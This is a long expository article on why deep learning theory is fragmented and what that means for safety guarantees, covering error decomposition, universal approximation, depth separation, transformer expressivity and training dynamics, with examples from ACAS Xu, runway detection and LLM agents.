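# Why deep learning theory is fragmented, and what that means for safety guarantees on neural networks

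## What would a theory of deep learning have to explain, and what counts as a guarantee?

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples. A programmer chooses the general form of a calculation, called a neural network, but leaves thousands or billions of its numbers unset. A training procedure then sets those numbers so that the network gives good answers on the examples. Researchers in deep learning theory try to explain why this works and predict when it will fail. They have partial accounts of what networks can compute, how training behaves, and why trained networks also work on new examples, but these accounts rest on different assumptions and nobody has unified them. However, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a unified theory is emerging.

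The gap matters most where a wrong answer can kill someone. Aviation aims for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours on large aircraft, and it built its safety record on engineers who specify and understand every step of a component. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik et al., 2026) points out that a neural network breaks this premise because its behaviour comes from data rather than an engineer's specification. The assurance then has to come from something else, and whether theory can provide it depends on what the theory explains and what counts as a guarantee.

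### Networks, training and error

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the non-linear step, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. The multipliers and constants are together called the network's weights (strictly, the constants are "biases") and are usually written θ. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of sums in a layer.

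Training needs a measure of failure. The loss is a number for how bad an output is on one example, for instance the squared difference between the network's answer and the right one. The average loss over the training examples is the training error, L(θ). Gradient descent starts from random weights, works out how the training error would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves all the weights a little way downhill:

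θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here ∇L, the gradient, is the list of slopes of L, one for each weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this step many times. Simon and colleagues list four ingredients of any deep learning system (the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule) and observe that researchers can record every weight and gradient during training. They think the obstacle to a theory is the complexity of how these ingredients interact.

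Users care about the error on new data, which is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source as the training data. Nobody knows the source in full, so this error can't be computed exactly, but testing on examples held back from training gives an estimate. The difference between the error on new data and the training error is the generalisation gap. All of this applies only if the source stays the same. If an aircraft flies to an airport unlike any in its training images, that is a distribution shift, and even a perfect estimate of error on the old source may be useless.

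### Three questions and one sum

Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that three things must go right at once for a trained network to be useful. Some setting of the weights has to give a good predictor (expressivity), the training procedure has to find such a setting or one nearly as good (optimisation), and the predictor it finds on a finite sample has to keep working beyond that sample (generalisation). Simon and colleagues recount that expressivity came first, with the simple artificial neurons of the mid-twentieth century, and that generalisation became the main concern once researchers had come to see learning as a statistical problem.

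An inequality ties the three together, and Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, organise their whole review around it. Write R(f) for the error of a predictor f on new data and Rₙ(f) for its error on n training examples. Let F be the set of all functions that a network of the chosen shape can represent, let f̂ be the one that training returns, and let R* be the lowest error that any predictor whatever could reach. R* is usually above zero, because real data contain noise. Then define:

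- approximation error A: the lowest R(f) in F, minus R*
- optimisation error O: Rₙ(f̂), minus the lowest Rₙ(f) in F
- finite-data error S: the largest difference between R(f) and Rₙ(f) for any f in F

Now take the best function in F, and name it g. The trained network's error on new data is at most S above its training error. Its training error is at most O above that of g, and the training error of g is at most S above g's own error on new data, which is R* + A. Adding up the steps gives

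R(f̂) ≤ R* + A + O + 2S

Suppose, with invented numbers, that noise makes a 2% error rate unavoidable, the network's shape adds 1%, stopping training short of the best fit adds 0.5%, and S is 3%. The bound counts S twice, so the network errs on at most 9.5% of new examples. If S is 60%, the bound is 123.5%, which is called vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%.

The inequality holds for any set of predictors, not just neural networks. The difficulty is finding good values for A, O and S that apply to the same network at the same time. A bigger network can represent more functions, which lowers A, but it can also raise S, because S depends on the worst function in F and a bigger F has more candidates. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, works out where the balance between A and S should lie, and notes that some practical networks are so far past this point that,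 by this reasoning, they should not be able to learn at all. Since they do learn, either S overstates the error caused by a finite sample, or something in training keeps the result away from the bad functions in F, or both.

Researchers mostly study one term at a time. *Optimization for deep learning* (2019) notes that work on generalisation often assumes training has found the best possible fit, while work on optimisation often leaves generalisation aside. Jiao and colleagues report some analyses that control all three terms together, but these cover specially structured networks trained with a modified form of gradient descent. The sum does not account for distribution shift, because R always refers to the old source.

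### What a guarantee quantifies over

Two functions can be close at every point of some set, or close on average over the data. Zhao stresses that closeness on average is much weaker, because a network can match its target well on average and still behave badly in regions where data almost never fall. Those regions may matter most for safety, since events such as near-collisions are rare.

Guarantees about networks differ in the same way, by what they cover.

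| What the guarantee covers | Example sentence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every input in a stated set, for one given network | "Whenever a fast intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and closing, this network does not rate 'clear of conflict' as the best advice." | Inputs outside the set |
| Most draws of the training data | "For at least 95 in 100 random training sets of this size, the trained network errs on at most 4% of new images from the same source." | An unlucky training set; the 4% |
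| The average input | "On new images from the same source, the network misplaces a runway corner by 0.7 pixels on average." | Large errors on rare images |
| Behaviour under stated assumptions about the world | "If the intruder holds its course and speed and our aircraft follows every advisory, the two never collide." | An intruder that turns |

Only the sentence about the fast intruder reports a real result. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved it for 42 networks, for own speeds of at least 980 feet per second and intruder speeds of at least 960. They used formal verification, in which a computer proves mathematically that a particular trained network meets a specification, a precise statement of what the network must and must not do. Such a proof is a worst-case guarantee, meaning that it allows no exceptions within the stated set of inputs, but that set can differ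 from one guarantee to another. The proof in *Reluplex* covers every point in a continuous range of distances, angles and speeds. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, guarantee correct output only at the points of a finite grid, and a real encounter will usually fall between those points.

In a guarantee over draws of the training data, the "95 in 100" refers to imaginary repetitions of the whole project, each with a fresh training set. A team with one training set and one network cannot tell whether it is among the five where the guarantee fails. The 4% error rate is also an average, so the errors may all fall on the same kind of image.

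Average-case predictions often come without a proof. Simon and colleagues favour accurate predictions of typical behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds, and test them by experiment, as physicists do. That may well be the better way to understand deep learning, but the resulting predictions can hardly be called guarantees.

Claims about the world are the ones passengers would call safety claims, and they need the most assumptions. A proof that two aircraft never collide has to model how the aircraft move and how quickly they respond to advice, as well as what the network computes.

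### A collision-avoidance controller

ACAS X is a planned family of systems that tell aircraft how to avoid each other. ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, gives turning advice. The original design is a table with a score for every possible advisory in every situation. Christensen and colleagues put the raw table at hundreds of gigabytes. The horizontal part still exceeds 2 gigabytes after engineers thinned it by a factor of about 180, but a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of working memory. A set of small networks can imitate the table in about 3 megabytes, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020).

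The prototype described by Katz and colleagues has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to either side, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers (those between input and output) of 50 units each, and roughly 13,300 weights. That is tiny by current standards, but a wrong advisory could still turn an aircraft towards the intruder.

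A useful guarantee here can be unusually concrete because the table serves as the specification, so the network should give the same advisory as the table in every situation the table covers. Most uses of deep learning have no comparable specification. But even perfect agreement would only establish what the network outputs, and the eventual goal is to prove that no starting position of the two aircraft leads to a collision. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* noted in 2020 that no such proof existed for the 45 networks. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) later followed the aircraft through successive advisories and found the compressed system unsafe.

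### A camera network that finds a runway

The second system uses camera images of the runway to help an aircraft land. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which one network draws a box around the runway, another finds features inside the box, such as the runway's four corners, and ordinary geometry converts the corner positions into the aircraft's position. Errors in one step carry over to the next, and *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) warns that an error in the box could compromise the entire landing guidance system.

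Valentin and colleagues trained a network for the corner-finding step. It takes a 224-by-224 image, about 50,000 pixels, and returns four points. From several kilometres away, a runway may be less than ten pixels wide. On a typical approach, an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight.

Any guarantee for such a system has to begin with its operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which it should work. Bougacha and colleagues specify an approach from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold, within three degrees to either side, on a descent path of 1.8 to 5.2 degrees, in good weather, towards a runway with standard threshold markings. The ideal guarantee would be that, on every approach inside this domain, the network either places each corner within two pixels of its true position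 or flags the image as one it cannot handle.

A proof about every input requires a precise definition of the set of inputs. Positions and angles can be defined by numerical limits, but no formula specifies which arrays of 50,000 pixels show a runway in good weather. Researchers therefore often settle for statistical guarantees. Conformal prediction, for example, uses held-back examples to choose a safety margin around each predicted box, so that the enlarged box contains the true runway in a stated share of new images, provided that these come from the same source as the examples.

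### A language model acting as an agent

A language model is a network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. It produces an answer by drawing one fragment after another. It becomes an agent when surrounding software lets its output trigger actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing a database. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kapravelos and Xu, 2026) lists leaking sensitive data and overwriting critical records among the risks.

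*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions, and a safety property as a rule about such sequences in temporal logic, a formal language for "always", "never" and "before". One example is that authentication must come before access to data. A useful guarantee might be that an agent's plan never sends a confidential file outside the company, whatever the task and whatever text the agent meets on the way. That guarantee is not enough on its own, because an agent that refuses every task also satisfies it. The paper therefore measures the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly with a plan that follows the rule. The collision-avoidance controller has the same problem, and some of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked forbid unnecessary turns.

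The same request can also produce different plans on different runs, so a guarantee may have to limit the probability of a bad outcome rather than rule it out. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) seeks formal bounds of this kind and notes that the probability of harmful output is rarely exactly zero. The randomness is in the model's output, whereas bounds over draws of the training data deal with randomness in the choice of examples.

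Engineers had a table of correct answers for the controller before they built the network. For an agent, someone must first turn a requirement stated in ordinary language into a formal rule, and the agent's possible inputs are all the text it might ever read. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce such rules, and concluded that no system yet gives a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task.

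## What can a neural network represent?

The approximation error A in the inequality above depends only on which functions a network of a given shape can represent, not on how the network is trained. Around 1990, mathematicians showed that one hidden layer with enough neurons can bring A arbitrarily close to zero for almost any reasonable target function. A neuron here is one weighted sum followed by a non-linear step. Researchers have since studied how many neurons this takes, when extra layers reduce that number, and which problems cannot be solved by transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

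### Universal approximation

George Cybenko proved the best-known version of the universal approximation theorem in 1989. For any continuous function f of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε above zero, some network with one hidden layer stays within ε of f at every point. Cybenko assumed a continuous activation function (the network's non-linear step) that approaches 0 for very negative inputs and 1 for very positive ones. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) recounts how others relaxed this assumption. Kurt Hornik showed in 1991 that any bounded, continuous, non-constant activation is enough, and Leshno and colleagues proved in 1993 that a continuous activation works exactly when it is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because a weighted sum of polynomials of degree p has degree at most p, however many neurons there are. ReLU is not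 a polynomial, so the 1993 result covers it.

The case of a single input shows why. Suppose the slope of f never exceeds C, and the interval from 0 to 1 is cut into m equal parts, where m is at least C/ε. Each cut has a neuron that switches from 0 to 1 when x passes it, weighted by the change in f since the previous cut. The neurons that are on add up to the value of f at the last cut x passed. Since x is at most 1/m beyond that cut, the error is at most C/m, which is no more than ε. If C is 2 and ε is 0.1, 20 neurons are enough. A steep smooth activation or the difference of two ReLUs can stand in for the switch.

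Cybenko's own proof covers any number of inputs and works by contradiction. If networks could not get close to every continuous function, it would be possible to assign positive and negative weights to the points of the cube, not all zero, so that every possible neuron's weighted outputs sum to zero. A very steep neuron outputs roughly 1 on one side of a flat cut through the cube and 0 on the other, so the total weight on each side of every flat cut would have to be zero. Only the all-zero weighting has that property, which is a contradiction. The proof shows that a suitable network exists but does not give its size or parameters.

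### How many neurons?

The switching construction extends to many inputs if small boxes replace the intervals, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a function of d inputs with slope at most ρ, Zhao counts about (ρ/ε)^d boxes. With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.1, one input needs 10 boxes, the five inputs of the collision-avoidance controller need 100,000, and the 50,000 pixels of a runway image need 10^50,000. Zhao argues that the difficulty lies in the problem and not just in the proof. A function that is merely continuous can vary independently in every box, so the network has to act as a lookup table. Each network in the ACAS Xu prototype has only 300 hidden neurons, so either the table it approximates is far more regular than continuity requires or the fit is fairly loose.

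In 1993 Andrew Barron identified a class of functions that avoid this growth. His assumption concerns how fast the function oscillates. Write f as a combination of waves, where f̃(w) is the amount of the wave with frequency vector w, and define

‖f‖ = ∫ ‖w‖ |f̃(w)| dw

This quantity, the Barron norm, is the total amount of wave in f with fast waves counting for more. If it is finite, then for every m there is a network with one hidden layer of m + 1 neurons whose mean squared error on a ball of radius r is at most

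4r²‖f‖² / m

The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, although it can enter through the norm.

The proof uses random sampling, as an opinion poll does. A function with a finite Barron norm can be written as an average over infinitely many neurons, and a random sample of m of them gives an estimate whose squared error, on average, shrinks like 1/m. At least one sample must do as well as the average, so a good network of that size exists. For example, Zhao calculates that the bell-shaped function exp(−π‖x‖²) has a Barron norm of at most √(2πd), so the bound on the squared error over a ball of radius 1 is 8πd/m. With 100 inputs, about 250,000 neurons guarantee a typical error of 0.1, whereas a grid over the same inputs with ten boxes to a side has 10^100 boxes.

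Barron's bound limits only the average error, whereas Cybenko's theorem limits the error at every point. Barron's bound also assumes that the function has a finite norm, which is a demanding condition and can be hard to check. A function with a sudden jump doesn't meet it. When the norm is finite, the number of neurons required grows with its square, so a wave that oscillates ten times as fast has ten times the norm and needs a hundred times as many neurons for the same error bound. For the runway network, nobody can write down the true function from images to corner positions, so nobody can calculate its norm.

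### What depth adds

So far every network has had one hidden layer. The clearest case for more layers comes from Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, and uses a function shaped like a tent. It rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute it on this interval:

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

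Feeding the output back into the same function gives t(t(x)). As x goes from 0 to ½, t(x) rises from 0 to 1, so t(t(x)) draws a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, t(x) falls from 1 back to 0, and t(t(x)) draws a second tent. The two tents have four straight pieces. Each further application of t doubles the number of pieces, so applying t ten times gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces.

A deep network computes this with one layer of two neurons per tent. The weighted sum that leaves one tent merges into the weighted sums at the start of the next, so no extra neurons are necessary, and ten layers use 20 neurons. (Telgarsky adds a third neuron per tent to keep the output at zero outside the interval.)

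A network with one hidden layer of N neurons has the form

F(x) = c + a₁ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + … + a_N ReLU(w_N x + b_N)

Each ReLU term is straight except at one point, where its weighted sum crosses zero. F can bend only where one of its terms bends, so it has at most N bends and N + 1 straight pieces. A function with 1,024 pieces has 1,023 bends, so the network needs at least 1,023 neurons.

| Tents composed | Straight pieces | Neurons in the deep network | Neurons in one hidden layer |
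|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | at least 7 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | at least 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | at least 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | at least 1,048,575 |

This count is about exact representation, but *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) shows that even approximating a deep network with a much shallower one can require exponentially many neurons. For every whole number k, Telgarsky gives a function computed by a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons. Any ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k neurons has an average error of at least 1/64 on that function. For k = 20, the deep network has about 24,000 neurons, and a 20-layer network with a million neurons still has at least this error.

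It is less clear what this means for functions that people want to compute. The ten-fold tent has a slope of 1,024, so its output swings from 0 to 1 when the input moves by about a thousandth. Engineers would not want a controller that reacted so strongly to sensor noise. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) gives an example whose steepness grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, but which still requires exponentially more neurons with one hidden layer than with two. Proving similar results for deeper networks may be very hard. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) shows that a proof that polynomial-size networks of some fixed depth, six or more, cannot approximate a particular well-behaved function would also prove a limit on threshold circuits. The "natural proofs barrier" in complexity theory is a known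 obstacle to proving such limits.

### What a transformer can compute

Threshold circuits also bound what transformers can compute. A threshold gate takes a set of bits and checks whether at least, or at most, a given number of them are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve when the depth stays fixed and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length n.

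A transformer reads text as a sequence of fragments called tokens. In each layer, every position gathers a weighted mix of information from other positions, a step called attention, and passes the result through a small network. The number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, assumed that for an input of n tokens, every number inside the transformer has at most a constant multiple of log n bits. They proved that TC⁰ circuits can then simulate the transformer. Their circuits are "uniform", which means that a single program with very little memory can write out the circuit for any input length. Roughly, the simulation works because a transformer processes all positions at once. Threshold gates can do the arithmetic for one layer in a fixed number of steps, and since the number of layers is fixed, so is the total number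 of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that this limit on what transformers can compute comes from the same parallelism that lets them train quickly on many processors.

Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ is smaller than P (the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time). If they are right, the result implies that transformers of this kind can't solve some familiar problems in general, such as working out what follows from a list of if-then rules. Suppose an agent has to decide, within a single token of output, whether rules like "anyone with permissions A and B also gets C" ever give a user access to a confidential file. No such transformer would answer correctly for lists of every length. One may still do so for all short lists, since the theorem applies only once the input is long enough, and Merrill and Sabharwal don't say how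 long that is.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how the kind of attention and the numerical precision determine which circuit class applies. Transformers with infinite precision and sufficiently powerful subnetworks can run any algorithm, but *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) calls infinite precision unrealistic for current architectures. At the other extreme, transformers with "hard" attention, where each attention step lets a position read only from the place with the highest score, cannot tell whether most of the bits in a string are 1.

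Deployed models use soft attention and a fixed number of bits, typically 16 or 32, so on very long inputs the assumption of log n bits gives them more precision than they have. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) reports a tighter limit for fixed precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the TC⁰ limit to precision far beyond anything practical, so the limit appears to hold for a single pass through the network even if precision increases.

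But language models now usually write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that their theorem doesn't cover a model that reads back its own output. Each token the model writes starts another pass through all the layers, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the reasoning. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that this lets transformers compute more. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), they showed that log-precision transformers with polynomially many intermediate steps can solve exactly the problems in P. The access-rule problem is in P, so some transformer of this kind can solve it.

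That result's most important assumption holds for deployed models, which do feed their output back in. But deployed models can only process a limited number of tokens, and an algorithm that takes n² steps on an input of 10,000 tokens would need 100 million tokens of reasoning at one token per step. The result also applies to the best possible weights, while a trained model may make a mistake at any step.

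Blank tokens take less time to process than written reasoning because the model reads them all in parallel. They give it extra positions to compute with but no extra sequential steps. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that they still increase what transformers can compute, and that with log precision and polynomially many blank tokens, transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰. The construction is further from practice than the one for written reasoning. A deployed model has to use one set of weights for every input length, but the construction builds separate weights and position labels for each length and encodes the circuit in the labels.

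### Ruling designs out

The impossibility results are more useful to a safety engineer because they hold for every setting of the weights, so more training data cannot overcome them. The count of bends works along any straight line through the space of inputs. An engineer could fix four of the controller's inputs, vary the distance to the intruder, and count how often the slope of a score in the table changes. If it changes 1,000 times, 300 neurons in a single hidden layer cannot reproduce the table exactly, although 300 neurons in six layers might. Likewise, an agent should not check arbitrarily long lists of access rules within one token. The designer can let it write out the steps or, better, use an ordinary program for the check.

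By universal approximation, some network matches any continuous table of scores to within any ε, but this does not guarantee that a trained network is safe. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* found that the aircraft collision-avoidance system was unsafe with the networks engineers had trained. Even a close match may not be enough, because the controller issues the advisory with the lowest score. If the two lowest scores differ by less than 2ε, an error of ε in each can make the controller issue the wrong one.

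Universal approximation also guarantees that dangerous networks exist. For any finite set of training images, there is a continuous function that places the runway corners correctly in all of them but is 50 pixels off in some other image. One large enough network can approximate this function as closely as another can approximate the correct one. Both networks fit the training data almost perfectly, and which one an engineer gets depends on how gradient descent searches among the weights.

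## Why does training find good solutions?

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training even a three-neuron network is NP-complete. In their network, two hidden neurons feed one output neuron, and each of the three outputs 1 if its weighted sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The task is to decide whether any setting of the weights gets every example in a given list right. A method that solved this quickly for every list, with any number of inputs per example, would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Yet gradient descent routinely brings the training error of networks with millions of weights close to zero.

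There is no contradiction, because the theorem is about the worst possible list of examples and a network with no neurons to spare. Real data may be easier, and spare neurons help a great deal. One hidden layer of n neurons can fit any n examples with distinct inputs. To do this, we can pick a direction along which all the inputs have different positions, then use the switching construction from universal approximation with one switch per example. So it may be obvious that an overparameterised network, one with more weights than training examples, can fit them perfectly. But gradient descent only follows the local slope, so it could easily stop in a dip where the training error is still high. This rarely happens, and theorists have explained why only for simplified versions of the network or the training.

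### Networks without the non-linear step

A deep linear network is a neural network without the non-linear step in each layer. It computes f(x) = W_L … W₂W₁x, where each W is a matrix of weights. Extra layers don't let it represent anything new, but they still affect training because their weights multiply each other.

The smallest example has one input and two layers of one weight each, so its output is w₁w₂x. If the right answer is sx and the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is

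L = ½(s − w₁w₂)²

The slopes of this loss with respect to w₁ and w₂ are −w₂(s − w₁w₂) and −w₁(s − w₁w₂). Both are zero only where w₁w₂ = s, which is a perfect fit, or where both weights are zero. The second point is a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The loss therefore has no poor local minimum where training could get stuck, and training from almost every starting point leads away from the saddle.

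Now let both weights start at the same small positive value and make the steps so small that training becomes a continuous motion, called gradient flow. The product a = w₁w₂ then obeys

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that training a deep linear network can split into separate equations, one for each component of the task. A component is a pattern in the inputs paired with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together in the data. With two layers of weights, the strength a that the network has learned so far follows da/dt = 2a(s − a), so it grows slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off at s. If every component starts at 0.001, one of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.04, when one of strength 1 has only reached 0.008. The weaker one is half learned at time 3.45. This ordering comes from depth, because with a single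 layer the equation would be da/dt = s − a, and components starting from zero would all be half learned at the same time.

The exact solution requires gradient flow, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and starting weights that line up with the components. Simon and colleagues report that non-linear networks also often learn simpler functions first, and that smaller starting weights and more layers strengthen this tendency in linear networks. A pattern that appears in few examples has a low strength even if it matters a lot when it appears. If the runway network behaves the same way, it may be slow to learn to handle images taken against a low sun, and the average loss would barely show the difference.

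### Networks that barely move

Another approach keeps the non-linear step but assumes that the weights stay close to their initial values θ₀. The network is then nearly equal to its straight-line approximation there:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the list of slopes of the output, one for each weight. The approximation is linear in the weights but usually not in x, so it can still represent complicated functions.

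Write f for the list of the network's outputs on the n training examples, y for the list of right answers, and take ½‖f − y‖², half the sum of squared errors, as the loss. Gradient flow moves the weights at the rate

dθ/dt = −Σⱼ ∇f(xⱼ)(fⱼ − yⱼ)

The output on example i changes at the rate ∇f(xᵢ) · dθ/dt. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

df/dt = −K(f − y), with Kᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ)

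The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. Each entry measures how much correcting the error on one example changes the output on another. In the straight-line approximation the slopes are fixed, so K is fixed too. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K, the loss falls at a rate of

(f − y)ᵀK(f − y) ≥ λ‖f − y‖² = 2λ × loss

The loss always shrinks at a rate of at least 2λ times its current value, so it falls at least exponentially, and at time t it is at most e^(−2λt) times its initial value.

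Suppose there are two training examples, and K has 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere. If both outputs are too high by the same amount, correcting one also helps correct the other, and the errors shrink like e^(−3t). If one output is too high and the other equally too low, the corrections partly cancel and the errors shrink like e^(−t). The smallest eigenvalue, λ, is 1, so at time 5 the loss is at most e^(−10), or less than 0.005%, of its starting value. The bound is only useful if λ is above zero, which requires the slope lists of the n examples to be linearly independent. That is possible only with at least n weights, which is why spare weights help gradient descent itself.

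The weights barely move because the network is wide. For example, a network with one hidden layer of m neurons can output the sum of the neurons' contributions divided by √m. At the start, the contributions are random and mostly cancel, so their sum is about √m and the output is about 1. During training, they can all shift in a helpful direction, so each contribution has to shift by only about 1/√m to change the output by 1. With 10,000 neurons, that shift is 0.01. As the width grows without limit, the straight-line approximation becomes exact.

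But if the hidden neurons barely change, the network learns no new features and only finds a better combination of the random ones it started with. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues named this "lazy" training. Zhao cautions that a theorem about lazy training may explain why wide networks converge without explaining how networks learn features. Simon and colleagues say the theory often overestimates how many examples a network needs. It may be more realistic for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model, for which they cite evidence of nearly linear behaviour. For the collision-avoidance controller, whose layers have 50 neurons, 1/√m is 0.14, which is not negligible.

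### Wide networks that learn features

If the output is divided by the width m instead of √m, even an infinitely wide network can learn features. Each neuron's contribution then has to shift by about 1 to change the output by 1, however wide the network is. The initial output is close to zero, and the learning rate has to grow with the width because the gradients are smaller.

The same contrast appears at ordinary widths. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. They train the larger network twice, changing only a constant that multiplies its output. When the constant is 0.1, the neurons' weights grow and gather around the three directions the smaller network uses. When it is 30, the weights hardly move, but the loss still falls. So a falling loss does not show whether a network has found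 the structure in its data.

Feature learning makes convergence harder to prove. The equation for df/dt still holds at each moment, but K now changes during training. The exponential bound requires K's smallest eigenvalue to stay above some positive number throughout. Theorists have proved that networks that learn features need fewer examples than kernel methods on certain artificial tasks, such as those where the inputs are Gaussian noise and the answer depends on only a few directions in them. Simon and colleagues see no unified framework for such results yet.

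The scaling does have a practical use. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu asked how a deep network's starting weights and learning rates should depend on its width. They wrote each as a constant times a power of the width, for instance η = η₀ · width^c, and looked for powers that give sensible behaviour at infinite width. Under every choice that lets the network learn without blowing up, its features either stay frozen or evolve during training. They called the version in which features evolve the maximal update parameterisation, or µP.

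Under µP, a learning rate that works well for a narrow network also works well for a wide one. Yang and colleagues showed this by training transformers of different widths on WikiText-2. With the usual scaling, the best learning rate fell as the width grew, but under µP it stayed almost the same. A developer can therefore tune the learning rate on a cheap small model and use it for a large one.

The theory doesn't fully explain why this transfer works so well. It describes infinite width, but real models have widths far smaller than their number of training examples, so the transfer depends on how quickly the best learning rate settles as width grows. The theory is even less clear about depth. Theorists can get a stable limit by shrinking each layer's contribution in proportion to either 1/depth or 1/√depth, but the two choices lead transformers to qualitatively different solutions. µP helps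 a developer choose a learning rate but doesn't guarantee that training will reach a low loss.

### The edge of stability

Gradient flow takes infinitely small steps, but real training takes finite ones, and these can overshoot. For a single weight x and the loss L = ½Sx², where S is the curvature, the slope is Sx. One step of gradient descent gives

x(new) = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

The weight approaches the minimum at zero if the multiplier 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1. For positive curvature, this means S < 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.02, the threshold is 100. At a curvature of 90 the multiplier is −0.8, so the weight jumps from side to side but gets closer each time. At a curvature of 110 the multiplier is −1.2, and after 20 steps the weight is 38 times as far from the minimum as it was at the start.

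The sharpness of a network's loss is its curvature in the most curved direction, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives). Traditional convergence proofs for gradient descent rely on the sharpness staying below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so that every step lowers the loss.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, showed that this assumption usually fails. They trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example in every step, and measured the sharpness. It kept rising until it reached about 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value for most of the remaining training. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell in the long run. They found this pattern in eleven small networks trained on 5,000 labelled photographs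 from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, and in a transformer trained on text.

In one experiment, researchers lowered the learning rate partway through training, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped near the new threshold, so the learning rate had been holding it down. A learning rate small enough to avoid the threshold would be impractical. For VGG, a standard image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 under an approximation of gradient flow. Staying below the threshold would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, but with a rate of 0.16 the network reached 99% training accuracy in 329 steps. An infinitely wide lazy network doesn't sharpen at all, which is another sign that lazy training describes networks like VGG poorly.

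If the curvature exceeds the threshold, why doesn't training blow up? Simon and colleagues credit a general explanation to Alex Damian and colleagues. Suppose the weights are a distance x from their average position w, along the sharpest direction u. The slope there is approximately

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w)

The middle term changes sign as the weights jump from side to side, so it averages out. The last term doesn't average out, because x² is always positive. It adds a small push towards lower sharpness to every training step, and larger jumps make this push stronger. So when the sharpness passes 2/η, the jumps grow until the push brings the sharpness back below 2/η, and then the jumps die down.

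### Training as a smooth path

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, a paper published at a conference in 2025, average over the jumps instead of following each one. With σ² for the average of x², the averaged weights follow what they call the central flow:

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

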